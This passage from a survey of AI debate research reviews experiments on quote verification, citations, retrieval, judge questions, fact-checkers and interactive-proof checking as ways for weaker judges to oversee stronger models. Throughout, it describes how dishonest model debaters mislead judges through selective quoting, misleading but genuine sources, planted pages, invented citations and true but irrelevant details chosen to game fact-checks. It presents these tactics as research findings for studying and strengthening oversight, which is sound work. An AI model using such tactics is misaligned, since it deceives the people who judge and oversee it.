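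Omitted quotations are harder to catch, because there is nothing to label. Khan and colleagues attributed 67% of the wrong verdicts in their debates at least partly to the honest debater's poor choice of quotations. Often the debater did not quote a line in the story that clearly proved the true answer or disproved an opponent's claim, or used up space repeating a quotation from an earlier round. In consultancies, where there was no opposing debater to supply the line, 74% of the errors came from the judge failing to extract it. Judges asked for contrary evidence and then could not tell whether the consultant was honest and had none or was dishonestly hiding it.

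Some true answers have no single line in the text that proves them. In 26% of the debates that judges got wrong in the same analysis, the true answer was hard to show with quotations, and in 14% it required a large inference or a guess beyond the text. (The shares overlap because an error could fall under several headings.) A story may show a character's jealousy through a dozen small actions and never name it. The debater defending the true answer then has to argue from the pattern, while the dishonest debater may need only one sentence in which the character denies being jealous. A judge who trusts only verified quotations is at a disadvantage in such cases.

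*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even if a protocol produces the correct verdict and every statement is accurate, it may not control what else the judge takes away from the transcript. A debater could select accurate material to suggest a particular interpretation or influence the judge's later decisions. Quote matching doesn't prevent this, because it checks each quotation separately and not the impression they create together.

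### Replications

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran Khan and colleagues' code as a course project, at a cost of about $60. GPT-4 Turbo again filled every role, on 40 QuALITY questions, but Fleming left out the step that picks the most persuasive of many drafts. The judge was right on 16 questions when it answered alone, 33 after a debate and 34 when it could read the story.

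Consultants arguing for the false answer fooled the judge on 27 of 40 questions, while dishonest debaters did so on 7. Fleming gives the average accuracy for consultancy as 57.5%, but this appears to be a mistake. The judge was right with 13 of the 40 dishonest consultants and 39 of the 40 honest ones, which makes 52 out of 80, or 65%. Accuracy with debate was still much higher, at 82.5%. With only 40 questions, the true win rate for dishonest debaters could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 32%, so the result is consistent with Khan and colleagues' 24% but doesn't make that estimate much more precise.

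Radhakrishnan's results are less encouraging. On 500 questions, a judge based on Claude 2 scored 67.2% without any arguments and 73.1% after reading a debate, a gain of only six points before any further training. Two features of the design may explain the small gain. The debaters never saw each other's arguments, so neither could answer a misleading quotation. The questions were also not limited to fiction, so general knowledge could help the judge with some of them, such as one on a magazine article about how an American president might conceal an affair. That would help explain the judge's high score without arguments.

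Together with the 2024 results of Kenton and colleagues, these studies suggest that debate helps on hidden passages across several groups and models, but how much it helps varies a good deal with the questions and how much the judge can guess.

### How much of the gain comes from the text

A judge without access to the story will do better after reading parts of it, whoever selects them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the quoted text rather than from the debate. Comparing debate with consultancy helps separate these effects, because a consultant can also quote from the story.

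| Judge accuracy (%) | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Judge with the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60 | 78 | 88 | 89 (borrowed figure) |
| Fleming, model judge | 40 | 65 | 82.5 | 85 |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and judges | not measured | 74 | 84 | 92.5 (estimate) |

In Khan and colleagues' study, one expert with quotations raised model judges' accuracy by six points over judging alone, and a second debater raised it by another 22. Human judges gained 18 points from the single expert and ten from the opponent. In Fleming's replication, the single expert added 25 points and the opponent 17.5. Quotations and one-sided argument thus account for between a fifth and two thirds of the total gain in these three comparisons.

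The opponent's share is partly text too, because the opponent often adds the line that the first expert left out. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because Michael and colleagues' judges saw less of the story in debates than in consultancies and still gave better verdicts. The difference was who chose the passages. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which also uses QuALITY with the story hidden from the judge, describes the set-up as forcing judges to decide solely on the quality of the arguments. That description omits the pieces of the story that judges also receive when debaters have a quote tool.

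Khan and colleagues also tested debate with nothing hidden, and it did badly. GPT-4 argued both sides of questions from ten public benchmarks, with another copy of GPT-4 as judge. Debate was less accurate than the best method of asking one model directly on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. When Claude 2, a weaker model, judged the GPT-4 debates, it did no better on general-knowledge questions than when it answered alone. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments to benefit. On a much harder set of graduate-level science questions, the debaters themselves seemed to lack the knowledge to make a persuasive case.

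Those experiments changed both the subject matter and the access to evidence, so the difference cannot be attributed to hidden text alone. A closer comparison would keep the same stories and let the judge read them during the debate. In Khan and colleagues' study, the judges who could read the story saw no debate, and at 92.5% accuracy they had little room to improve.

Carro and colleagues report a related reservation from Kenton and colleagues, that verified quotes and privileged access to the text limit how fully experiments on QuALITY can test the advantages that theory predicts for debate. The theory concerns a judge who reasons less well than the debaters and needs help following an argument, whereas a quote tool gives the judge a reliable fact that they could have checked alone by reading the text.

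## Citations and web retrieval

Quote matching depends on everyone accepting one source text. On a question about the wider world, a debater has to find and cite a source. The protocol then needs a way to check that the source exists, supports the claim and deserves trust. Software can check that the source exists, but the other two checks take judgement, often from another language model, which can also be wrong.

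Developers trained models to cite sources before anyone tested citations in debates. GopherCite, which Menick and colleagues described in 2022, supported its answers with verified quotes. By 2023, researchers were auditing AI search engines for citations that did not back up the sentences they followed.

### From claim to label

A citation goes through five steps on its way to the judge, and errors can enter at each of them.

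| Step | What happens | Error that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A debater states a fact | The statement is too vague for any source to settle, or packs several facts together |
| Retrieval | A search tool returns pages | The best page is missing, or the results include outdated, unreliable or planted ones |
| Citation | The debater attaches a page to the claim | The page does not exist, concerns something else, or tells only part of the story |
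| Support check | Software, a model or a person compares the page with the claim | The checker confirms only that the page exists, or accepts partial support |
| Label | The judge sees the result | The judge reads "verified" as "true", or counts labels without reading the sources |

*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a real error that could pass through all of these steps. An existing fact-checking system that used a single language model checked the claim that 52% of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas. Its search found a recent source that gave 52% and an older one that gave 36% for 2008. The model relied on the older source and rejected the claim.

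A dishonest debater could do the same on purpose. The page is real, and a quotation from it would match word for word. A support checker would also find the 36% figure there, and would catch the problem only if it compared the dates. Otherwise, the judge would see a verified citation for a false answer.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that AI research tools should link every key claim to specific evidence, record how that evidence bears on the claim, expose contradictions between sources, and make claims easy to check. A debate tool that followed these principles would show the judge both Nigerian figures with their dates.

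### Citation precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a text cites its sources:

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

citation recall = statements with a supporting citation / all statements that need one

Suppose a debater makes ten factual statements and cites one source for each of eight of them, and five of those citations support their statements. Citation precision is 5/8, or 63%, and citation recall is 5/10, or 50%.

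Citation precision alone is easy to game. A debater who correctly cites one harmless fact and leaves nine other claims without a source has perfect precision and 10% recall. A dishonest debater could cite every date and place name and leave out a citation only for the false statement that decides the question. The judge would see only valid citations, so a citation rule also has to mark the claims that lack a source.

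*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training AI research agents, uses a language model to score citation recall and precision. For recall, an uncited sentence scores zero if the model decides that it states something that needs a source, such as a number, a comparison or an attribution. For precision, the model rates a cited passage as relevant if it supports some key points of the statement, and as irrelevant only if the two are almost unrelated. This standard is lenient for a debate, since misleading sources are usually on topic.

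### How often AI citations hold up

Invented references are becoming a smaller part of the problem. *BizSage* (2026), a paper on a system for business research, cites earlier studies in which language models working without such a system invented between 14% and 95% of their references. It found no invented references among its own system's 894 citations, and only five in one rival system's output and two in another's. But about 40% of one rival's real citations came from unrelated fields.

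*OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined citations in AI answers to unsolved biomedical questions, checking separately whether each cited paper existed and whether it supported the claim. A model judge found that, of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Counting partial support raises precision from 37% to 84%.

A second model judge estimated the share of wrong papers at 10.6%, one-third lower than the first judge's estimate. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in a paper. The gap between the two estimates gives an idea of how much a verdict on support can depend on the checker.

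*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) audited AI search engines and research agents and found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%, depending on the system. Many statements had no support in the system's own listed sources. Answers to debatable questions were often one-sided, including in the longer "deep research" reports, although those were less overconfident.

Nobody in these audits was trying to deceive the reader. In a debate, a dishonest debater has a reason to choose misleading sources, but the opponent has a reason to expose them.

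### Retrieval in debates before a judge

No study appears to have run the same debates with and without a citation rule and counted how often the dishonest debater won. The closest experiment with model judges is in *Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which added retrieval to an existing debate format. Two teams of GPT-4o agents argued over whether a news claim was true or fake, and a panel of GPT-4o judges chose a side. In the version with retrieval, software picked out up to five names or concepts from the claim, searched Wikipedia for them and sorted the passages into supporting, refuting and neutral. The debaters used these passages in their arguments.

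On 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes assessed in the first half of 2025, the dishonest win rate fell from 25.9% without retrieval to 22.1% with it, a net change of 17 claims. On two other collections it fell by 1.4 and 2.8 percentage points. All three decreases were small.

Retrieval helped a single GPT-4o model more than it helped debate, raising the model's accuracy on the Snopes claims from 60.0% to 69.4%. Debate was already 74.1% accurate without retrieval, so it had fewer errors to correct. Han and colleagues also gave the retrieved material to the judges, so some of debate's improvement may have come from the judges reading it.

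With retrieval, the panel accepted 49 of the 252 false claims (19%) and rejected 50 of the 196 true ones (26%). The dishonest side therefore won somewhat more often when attacking a true claim than when defending a false one.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence with human judges. GPT-4o debaters argued over 121 claims about COVID-19, on which the judges already held strong beliefs. The researchers collected web sources for both sides to cite, including misinformation pages that endorsed the false version of a claim, which they say were often hard to find. The judges read the arguments and citations but could not open the sources.

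Judges chose the right answer in 70.1% of 448 debates, up from 63.2% before reading them, so the dishonest debater won 29.9% of the time. In 448 consultancies, their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The paper's breakdown of the consultancies implies that dishonest consultants won about 144 of 230 sessions, or 63%, although judges had held the false view in only 90 of them (39%) beforehand. A lone consultant could therefore spread a falsehood using citations that nobody could open, while adding an opponent with its own citations reduced the number of judges who believed the falsehood.

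Both protocols included citations, so the comparison measures the value of adding an opponent, not the value of citations. It probably also overstates debate's advantage, because the consultancies came first and Rahman and colleagues then selected 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

He et al. kept the debate format the same and varied the evidence. Two GPT-4o-mini debaters argued from the same evidence before a GPT-4o moderator, one supporting a claim and the other refuting it. The 500 claims came from fact-checking organizations. The debaters had no evidence, evidence from an automatic search, or the evidence that human fact-checkers had used. The study did not test retrieval, so the debaters could not search for more.

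| Accuracy (%) | No evidence | Automatic search | Fact-checkers' evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o model | 34.4 | 52.2 | 64.2 |
| Majority vote of three | 47.6 | 54.4 | 71.2 |
| Two models cooperating | 40.6 | 57.0 | 75.2 |
| Debate | 41.6 | 57.4 | 75.8 |

Better evidence raised the accuracy of debate by 34 points, while having the models argue instead of cooperate added one point at most. The moderator could answer that there was too little evidence or that the evidence conflicted, so these error rates can't be read as dishonest win rates. The results suggest that, in a debate about the real world, the quality of the search can matter far more than the rules of argument.

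### Retrieval in group discussions

Many systems that developers call "multi-agent debate" are closer to group discussion. Nobody assigns the models opposing answers, and they can revise their answers and agree. Such a system has no dishonest debater, so its results show whether retrieval helps models correct honest mistakes.

*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) pairs a model that searches a collection of Wikipedia articles with one that searches the live web. Each states a view, reads the other's answer, rewrites its search query and tries again. A judge decides only if the models have not reached a satisfactory agreement after three rounds.

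The researchers compared this with three alternatives on four sets of 200 claims. GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 47.0%, group discussion without retrieval 52.9%, discussion with documents fetched once at the start 68.0%, and the full system 71.0%. With Llama 3.3 70B, the figures in the same order were 58.4%, 45.9%, 56.5% and 74.0%, so both kinds of discussion without fresh evidence scored lower than that model alone.

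The improvement seems to come mainly from the variety of sources. When both agents used the same kind of search, accuracy averaged about 63%, eight points lower than when they used different kinds. Rewriting the query each round added between zero and 2.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance with 200 claims per set.

The system includes a support check called faithfulness. A model splits each answer into separate statements and decides whether each one follows from the retrieved documents:

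faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

If the score is below 0.7, the discussion continues even when the agents agree. A second score, which measures whether the answer addresses the question, works the same way with a threshold of 0.8. Removing these checks lowered accuracy on all four sets, by up to 4.5 points.

Developers also have to decide when models must search. *MAD-Fact* (2025) describes three rules for a group of three models: searching is optional, every model must search before speaking, or searching becomes compulsory only if the first round ends in disagreement. Compulsory searching is meant to counter overconfidence, since a model that is confident in a falsehood has no reason to check it. A compulsory rule would also be useful in a debate because a dishonest debater might avoid searching.

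### Selective sourcing by both sides

Genuine citations, like verified quotes, can still mislead. In *Beyond Risk Cues*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system for deciding whether a YouTube video is a scam, in which one debater argues that it is and the other that it isn't. Software checks text quotations by exact match, but it marks a reference to a video frame as verified if the frame exists, without checking what the frame shows.

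One video's title asks whether the investment scheme Bitconnect is a scam. The debater defending the video cited the title and description as signs that it was investigating the scheme. The other debater cited the same description, which invites viewers to join through the uploader's link, and a frame that promises daily profits. All 12 citations in the debate passed the check, and the judge correctly decided that the video was a scam.

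To measure how easily such citations mislead a judge, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write three arguments for the wrong answer about each video, using only genuine evidence. They kept the one that most misled a small model, then measured how often it made a judge switch to the wrong answer after answering correctly without any argument. The rate was 57.6% for GLM-4.1V, a small model, and 0.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

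When judges saw both sides' openings and rebuttals, the rate fell to 10.5% for GLM-4.1V and from 8.4% to 1.6% for the larger Qwen3-VL model. It rose slightly for two models that had rarely been misled before, to 0.9% for Gemini and 1.6% for Claude Opus 5.5.

All of these judges could see the video's text and frames. A judge who saw only the debaters' citations would probably be easier to mislead. Wang and colleagues checked citations in every version they tested, so their results don't show how much the check contributes.

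Selective sourcing can also lead a judge to refuse to decide. In debates run by He and colleagues, a small Llama model acting as moderator declared the evidence conflicting in 26.2% of the cases where another verdict was correct, compared with 12.6% for the same model working alone. Training the moderator on earlier debates reduced this to 1.5%. A verdict of "conflicting evidence" may help a dishonest debater with a weak case as much as a win would.

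### Unreliable and planted pages

A support check compares a claim with a page, so it can't detect that the page is false. A model that accurately repeats a false page gets full marks on the faithfulness score that Jeong and colleagues use. Han and colleagues ask their judges to score the reliability of sources, but they don't report whether this made a difference.

None of these experiments planted false pages in the search results. The closest test, *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), gave false information to some models in a group discussion and compared the group with a majority vote among models that had received the same information. When one model was misinformed, discussion was never significantly better than voting. On a set of ethics questions, discussion was worse for all three models tested, by 0.07 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Discussion was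 better only when most of the group was misinformed.

The misinformed model changed more minds because it disagreed with the others more often, not because it was unusually persuasive. None of the models was trying to deceive, but a dishonest debater would use a planted page deliberately. Its opponent could search for evidence against the page, but this would help only if the search tool returned some.

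### Judges who count citations

Citations can sway readers who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Participants chose whether to check, so some may have checked because they were already suspicious.

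Model judges have similar weaknesses. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) aimed to measure how much book citations, website references and quotations from famous people sway them. *The Silent Judge* (2025) examined labels stating who wrote a response or when. Judges preferred responses labelled as written by an expert, then by a person, then by a language model, and last by an unknown author. They also preferred responses dated 2025 to those dated 1950. On one test set, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 points and Gemini's by four.

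*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which a model adds one or two invented citations and academic jargon to a wrong answer without changing its claim. The model also rewrites the right answer to sound casual and hesitant. Because both answers change, errors on this test can't be blamed on the citations alone, but a dishonest debater could combine the same tricks.

A judge that can check the evidence can still be misled. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model judge was checking whether another system had moved a database correctly. It confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but it had also received a false warning presented as an expert's, and it rejected the work with a score of 0.70. Without the warning, the score was 0.99. A wrong label on a citation might similarly override a judge's own reading of the source.

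People can also form a false belief after reading a well-sourced debate. Han and colleagues warned participants that AI explanations might be unreliable, then showed them the verdicts, transcripts and retrieved evidence from the team's debate system. When the system had wrongly judged a false claim to be true, only 42.0% of answers were correct, compared with 59.6% among people who saw the claim alone. A professional fact-check raised accuracy to 81.2%, but adding the AI's mistaken debate lowered it to 68.0%.

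## Questions from the judge

A judge who doubts a quotation or citation can also question the debaters, who answer in their next speeches, or send the claim to a fact-checker. The fact-checker is a program or model that can see the source and has no stake in the verdict.

### Interactive debate

Khan and colleagues ran their debates in two forms. In static debate, the judge read a finished transcript and decided. In interactive debate, the judge could write a message between rounds, asking either debater for clarification or pointing to a sub-problem, and everyone saw the message in the transcript. There were three rounds, so the judge could write two messages. The judge could not end the debate early, because Michael and colleagues had found that judges tend to stop too soon.

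Human judges picked the true answer 88% of the time whether or not they could ask questions. Khan and colleagues call this surprising, because questions let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are least sure about.

The human judges may have had little room to improve. The borrowed accuracy figure for people who could read the stories was 89%, although Khan and colleagues expected the true ceiling to be higher because they kept only questions that every untimed annotator had answered correctly. Model judges had plenty of room, but their accuracy fell. On 400 questions, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the judge's messages and several models ruled on the same transcripts, and none did better than with plain debate. Only GPT-4-Turbo was reading its own questions, so the other models' results are weak evidence on whether a judge benefits from asking questions.

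Elasky and colleagues tried judge questions in a setting where nothing is hidden from the judge. In preliminary experiments with Qwen3.5-122B, the questions had no significant effect on accuracy, and the team left the questions out of the main study for simplicity. Preliminary experiments can easily miss a small effect, but these give no reason to expect that questions work better across a capability gap than across an information gap.

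### A judge who chooses when to stop

Michael and colleagues gave the judge a larger role. The judge first reads the question and states a probability for each answer, along with any initial thoughts. The two debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B take turns until the judge ends the debate.

On each turn the judge can write up to 750 characters. They can ask questions, explain how they currently read the evidence, or tell one side what it still has to prove. They also update their probabilities, which both debaters can see. The software shows the judge a round's two speeches only when both are ready, because the dishonest debater often takes longer to write and the delay would reveal which debater that is.

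At the end the judge receives a score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability the judge gives the true answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with 50% on each answer scores −1. The best possible score is 0. The experimenters paid judges by the hour, whatever their score, and ranked them on a leaderboard by average score.

The penalty of 0.05 per round makes the judge weigh whether another round is worthwhile. Suppose the judge gives the true answer 70%. Stopping there scores log₂(0.70), or about −0.515. If one more round raises the probability to 72.5%, the score is −0.464 − 0.05, or −0.514, which is slightly better. In general, another round improves the score only if it multiplies the probability on the true answer by more than 2^0.05, about 1.035.

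A real judge does not know which answer is true, and the next round may lower their confidence as well as raise it. A judge who is 70% sure of an answer, and whose probabilities are accurate, expects a score of:

0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3) = −0.881

Suppose a judge at 70% expects another round to leave them at either 82% or 58%, with equal chance. The same calculation gives −0.680 at 82% and −0.981 at 58%, an average of −0.831. Subtracting the 0.05 penalty brings the expected score to −0.881, the same as stopping at 70%. So the judge should continue only if they expect the round to move them by at least about 12 points in either direction.

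Michael and colleagues included the penalty because a debate without one could run until the debaters had revealed the whole story, leaving no information gap to study. In the human debates, a round was worth the penalty on average. Judges gained 0.09 bits a round (the score is also in bits), and their average score was −0.89. In the human consultancies, they gained 0.01 bits a round and averaged −1.24, worse than they would have scored by stopping immediately at 50%.

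The rule works only as well as judges can estimate their own accuracy. Judges who were at least 95% confident at the end of a human debate were right 88% of the time. They put their chance of being wrong at 5% or less when it was actually 12%, so they saw almost no value in another round.

In human debates, 33% of wrong verdicts (about eight debates) were partly due to the judge stopping after the opening round or right after changing sides. In consultancies, where there was no opponent to hear from, the same two errors accounted for 12% of wrong verdicts.

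These shares describe only the wrong verdicts. If judges also stopped after one round in many of the debates they got right, the 33% may overstate the harm from stopping early. Michael and colleagues propose requiring an extra round or raising the reward for a correct verdict. Halving the penalty would have a similar effect, because a rise from 70% to just 71.2% would then be enough to justify another round. All three changes would make debates longer, including the many in which the judge is already right.

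### Why questions may add so little

In a debate about a text hidden from the judge, the judge is the least able to think of a good question because they don't know what the text contains. The honest debater has read the text and gains by raising the point that would hurt its opponent most. The judge may therefore often ask for something the honest debater was about to say anyway.

Results from consultancy, where only the judge challenges the expert, fit this explanation. Khan and colleagues found that model judges in consultancy became more accurate with more rounds, and suggested that asking more questions made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant. Honest and dishonest consultants both became less persuasive. Michael and colleagues describe a judge who got the key evidence out of a consultant by careful questioning, but failure to do this was the most common error behind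 wrong verdicts in their human consultancies.

A question also helps only if the debaters answer it. In 5% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the honest debater had not addressed the judge's concern. That is about three debates. This error could occur only in interactive debates, so it probably accounted for nearer one in ten of the interactive debates that judges got wrong. With 150 words a turn, answering the judge leaves less room for answering the opponent. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges complained that they struggled to get new quotations from GPT-4 debaters however they asked.

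Both debaters also see the judge's questions and published probabilities. Suppose the judge in the harbour story writes, "I lean towards yes unless somebody sent her home." The honest debater now knows to quote the harbourmaster's order. The dishonest debater learns that the order is the main threat to its case and can argue, before the line is quoted, that leaving with permission is still desertion. Without the message, it might have spent the turn on the ship's signals.

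Human judges often wrote in their messages which answer they were leaning towards, so Khan and colleagues removed the judge's last message from Michael and colleagues' transcripts before using them to train a model judge. Michael and colleagues found that in 29% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the dishonest debater had played to the judge's false intuition, which is easier to do when the judge has stated it.

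Accuracy could be the same with and without the judge's questions because good questions correct some verdicts while others help the wrong side win. Comparing debates in which debaters see the judge's questions and probabilities with debates in which they see only the questions would help separate these effects. Counting how many verdicts changed in each direction would also help.

Questions might matter more when the right answer depends on what the judge means. In the reading test, the true answer is whatever the question's author intended, and both debaters and judges know this. A real user's question may be ambiguous in ways that only the user can clarify. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters might then need to ask the judge for information before committing to an answer. They also warn that a debater could use that exchange to persuade the judge to frame the question in a way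 that leads to an answer against the judge's interests.

### Asking a fact-checker

A fact-checker avoids some of these problems because it isn't trying to win the debate. An informal experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 tested what happens when the judge can ask it only a few questions.

The researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 write three page-long descriptions of fictional worlds, with political systems, historical events and unresolved problems. Each of the 106 questions about these worlds required combining several facts and had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question is whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its rival's. The correct answer is that the blockade strengthened the economy, because it forced the country to develop iron smelting while the rival lost 60% of its toll revenue.

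Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B debated each question for three rounds, and both could see the description. The researcher ran three debates per question, which gave 318 transcripts. The judge, either the same 70B model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, read the transcript without the description and could not speak to the debaters.

Before ruling, the judge could ask a fact-checker whether the description supported a claim from the debate. The fact-checker, another copy of the 70B model, could answer yes, no or "not addressed", and was told to reject any other kind of question. The researcher allowed the judge 0, 1, 2 or 5 questions on all 318 transcripts. Only the larger judge was tested with 20 questions, on 39 transcripts, because that many exchanges did not fit in the smaller judge's context window.

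| Dishonest win rate (%) | 0 questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B judge | 1.9 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| 8B judge | 18.6 | 21.4 | 26.1 | 23.0 | not tested |

Both judges did worse when they could ask a few questions. The larger judge was fooled in 6 of the 318 debates when it had no way to check anything, and in 30 when it could ask two questions. Its error rate with five questions was still higher than with none.

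The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without questions but wrongly with them, and found two main causes. One was that the fact-checker wrongly answered no when the judge checked a true or roughly true claim by the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text says that the Directorate paid and does not mention a dispute, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed". It answered no instead, and the judge counted that against the honest side. This kind of fact-checking error accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new errors.

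The other cause was true but irrelevant claims. The judge picked one made by the dishonest debater, the fact-checker confirmed it, and the judge concluded that that debater had the better case. This caused about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors.

In both cases the judge gave a single check too much weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fact-checker rejects 10% of honest debaters' claims and 25% of dishonest debaters' claims. A judge who is 95% sure of an answer checks one claim by its defender, and the fact-checker rejects it. The odds in favour of the answer fall from 19:1 to 7.6:1 (19 × 0.10/0.25), so the judge should still be 88% sure and should not change the verdict. A confirmed claim from the other side would move the odds even less, since 75% of dishonest debaters' claims pass the check in this example.

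For the larger judge, this may also explain why five questions did less harm than one or two, since one wrong or irrelevant reply matters less among several. Verified quotes had the same problem, because a judge that follows a label also follows it when it is wrong. The problem is worse here because the judge chooses what to check from what the debaters have said, so a dishonest debater that expected a fact-check could fill its speeches with true, easily confirmed details. The debaters in this experiment never saw the replies and were not told to do this.

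The figures are more reliable for the larger judge, whose increase from 6 errors to 28 or 30 is too big to be chance. For the smaller judge, only the result with two questions clearly differs from the result with none, and even that comparison treats the 318 debates as independent when they cover 106 questions about three worlds. The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence, because a judge that still made errors at the 1.9% rate it showed without questions would make none in 39 debates nearly half the time.

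A judge that knows nothing about a fictional world and can check nothing should not be right 98% of the time without asking questions, unless something in the debates reveals the answer. In the blockade question, the correct answer comes with precise figures and the wrong one has none, which a judge might notice. The same model also played both debaters and the larger judge, and the researcher suggests it may have been too weak to construct convincing but subtly wrong arguments. Against stronger dishonest debaters, the judge would make more errors without questions, and a fact-checker might help more.

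This is a single study by one person, posted without peer review. It used one family of models and a fact-checker that made mistakes. The researcher sees the wrong replies as more a design fault than a weakness of debate, and thinks stronger judges would make the other error less often. Still, people also misread fact-checks and trust speakers who get irrelevant details right. The experiment shows that adding a source of true information can help the dishonest side when the judge doesn't know how much weight to give each answer.

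### Accepting only on passed checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* addresses this by fixing in advance how much each check counts. It draws on interactive proofs in computer science, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier who chooses what to test. Here the prover is a language model, the verifier is a person, and there is no second debater.

The person can ask the model anything, but only certain checks count as evidence. Each of these must have a known limit, q, on the chance that a false claim passes it, however cleverly the model answers. People make mistakes, so the design also needs a lower limit, c, on the chance that the person carries out the check correctly. Together they give the highest chance that a false claim passes the check as actually performed:

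q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The review starts with an evidence value of 1. Each passed check divides the value by q̄, and a failed check ends the review in rejection. The person accepts the claim when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest acceptable chance of accepting a falsehood. For δ = 5%, the threshold is 20. If the person runs out of time first, they reject the claim. Clarifying questions can guide the person to a better check, but the answers don't change the evidence value.

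The guarantee holds because a false claim passes each check with probability at most q̄. Passing divides the value by q̄ and failing sets it to zero, so the value averages at most 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. The full proof shows that this holds even if the model adapts its answers to everything said so far and the person stops at any point.

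The paper gives an example that suits the method, checking a claimed product of two large tables of numbers (matrices). Instead of multiplying the matrices, the person picks a random list of zeros and ones, uses a calculator to multiply it through both sides, and compares the results. Each test catches a wrong product at least half the time, so q = 0.5. A person who runs five tests and is about 99% reliable on each accepts a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the matrices in full is an exact check, but a person who does it correctly only 93.8% of the time could accept a false claim up to 6.2% of the time. These reliability figures are assumptions chosen for the example.

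In another example, a model claims that a schedule of ten conference sessions has no clashes. The claim breaks down into 100 requirements, such as that two sessions with the same speaker do not overlap. The person checks one requirement at random. If the schedule contains a single clash, that check has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. With c = 0.9, q̄ is 0.991, and reaching the threshold takes 332 passed checks in a row. The method would be useless to a person with time for 20 checks, because they would reject every schedule, good or bad. If they used only a fifth of their checks on random draws and the rest on following up the conversation, they would need 1,663. Checking all 100 requirements once would be much quicker.

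This design would remove the cause that most affected the smaller judge in the forum experiment. A true but irrelevant detail has no known chance of exposing a false claim, so confirming it adds nothing to the evidence value. In the schedule example, the person also writes the list of requirements before the conversation starts, so the model cannot steer them towards the parts of the schedule that are fine.

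The design does not remove the other cause. If the fact-checker wrongly judged a true claim false, the review would end in rejection, a harsher response than the 70B judge's. The design protects against accepting false claims but rejects more true ones. That is acceptable when one model makes one claim, because rejection only leaves the person unconvinced. In a debate, the judge has to choose between two answers, so rejecting the true one makes the dishonest debater win. The guarantee would carry over only if the judge checked each answer separately and could reject both.

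Many questions also have no list of requirements to draw from. Whether a blockade strengthened a country's economy depends on how several facts combine, and it is hard to say what fraction of possible checks would expose the wrong answer. The paper covers only claims that are definitely true or false and that the person can test, and it leaves each application to justify its own values of q and c. It does not test the method on people, but it proposes a study comparing one full check, small checks on evidence supplied in advance, and small checks on evidence that people request. Comparing the last two would directly measure whether being able to request evidence helps.

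Its only experiments use models, and the model playing the verifier asked free-form questions instead of following the method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the right answers to 198 graduate-level science questions but defended a wrong answer to each, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). It accepted 18 (9.1%) when Sonnet also knew that its questioner was a smaller model, but the difference could be chance. When Sonnet answered the same questions sincerely, it got 47 wrong, and Haiku accepted 7 of those answers (15%) without any revision. Those questions were probably harder to check, since Sonnet itself had gone wrong on them.

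On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones. A stronger pair, with GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro questioning, separated the two better on the same questions, accepting 37% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. The paper suggests that a verifier like Haiku may lack the knowledge to check difficult claims and may question only the parts it partly understands.

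## Cross-examination by the opponent

Debaters have already read the debate so far when they answer a judge's question, so a dishonest one can pick whichever answer suits it at that point. In the harbour story, the dishonest debater first accused Brandt of leaving without permission. Once the harbourmaster's order came out, it accused her instead of leaving at all before the end of her shift.

Designers of AI debate protocols have tried to stop persuasive falsehoods from winning by making debaters state their position before they argue, and by letting each debater question its opponent in a way that prevents the opponent from adjusting its answers.

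### Naming the lie in advance

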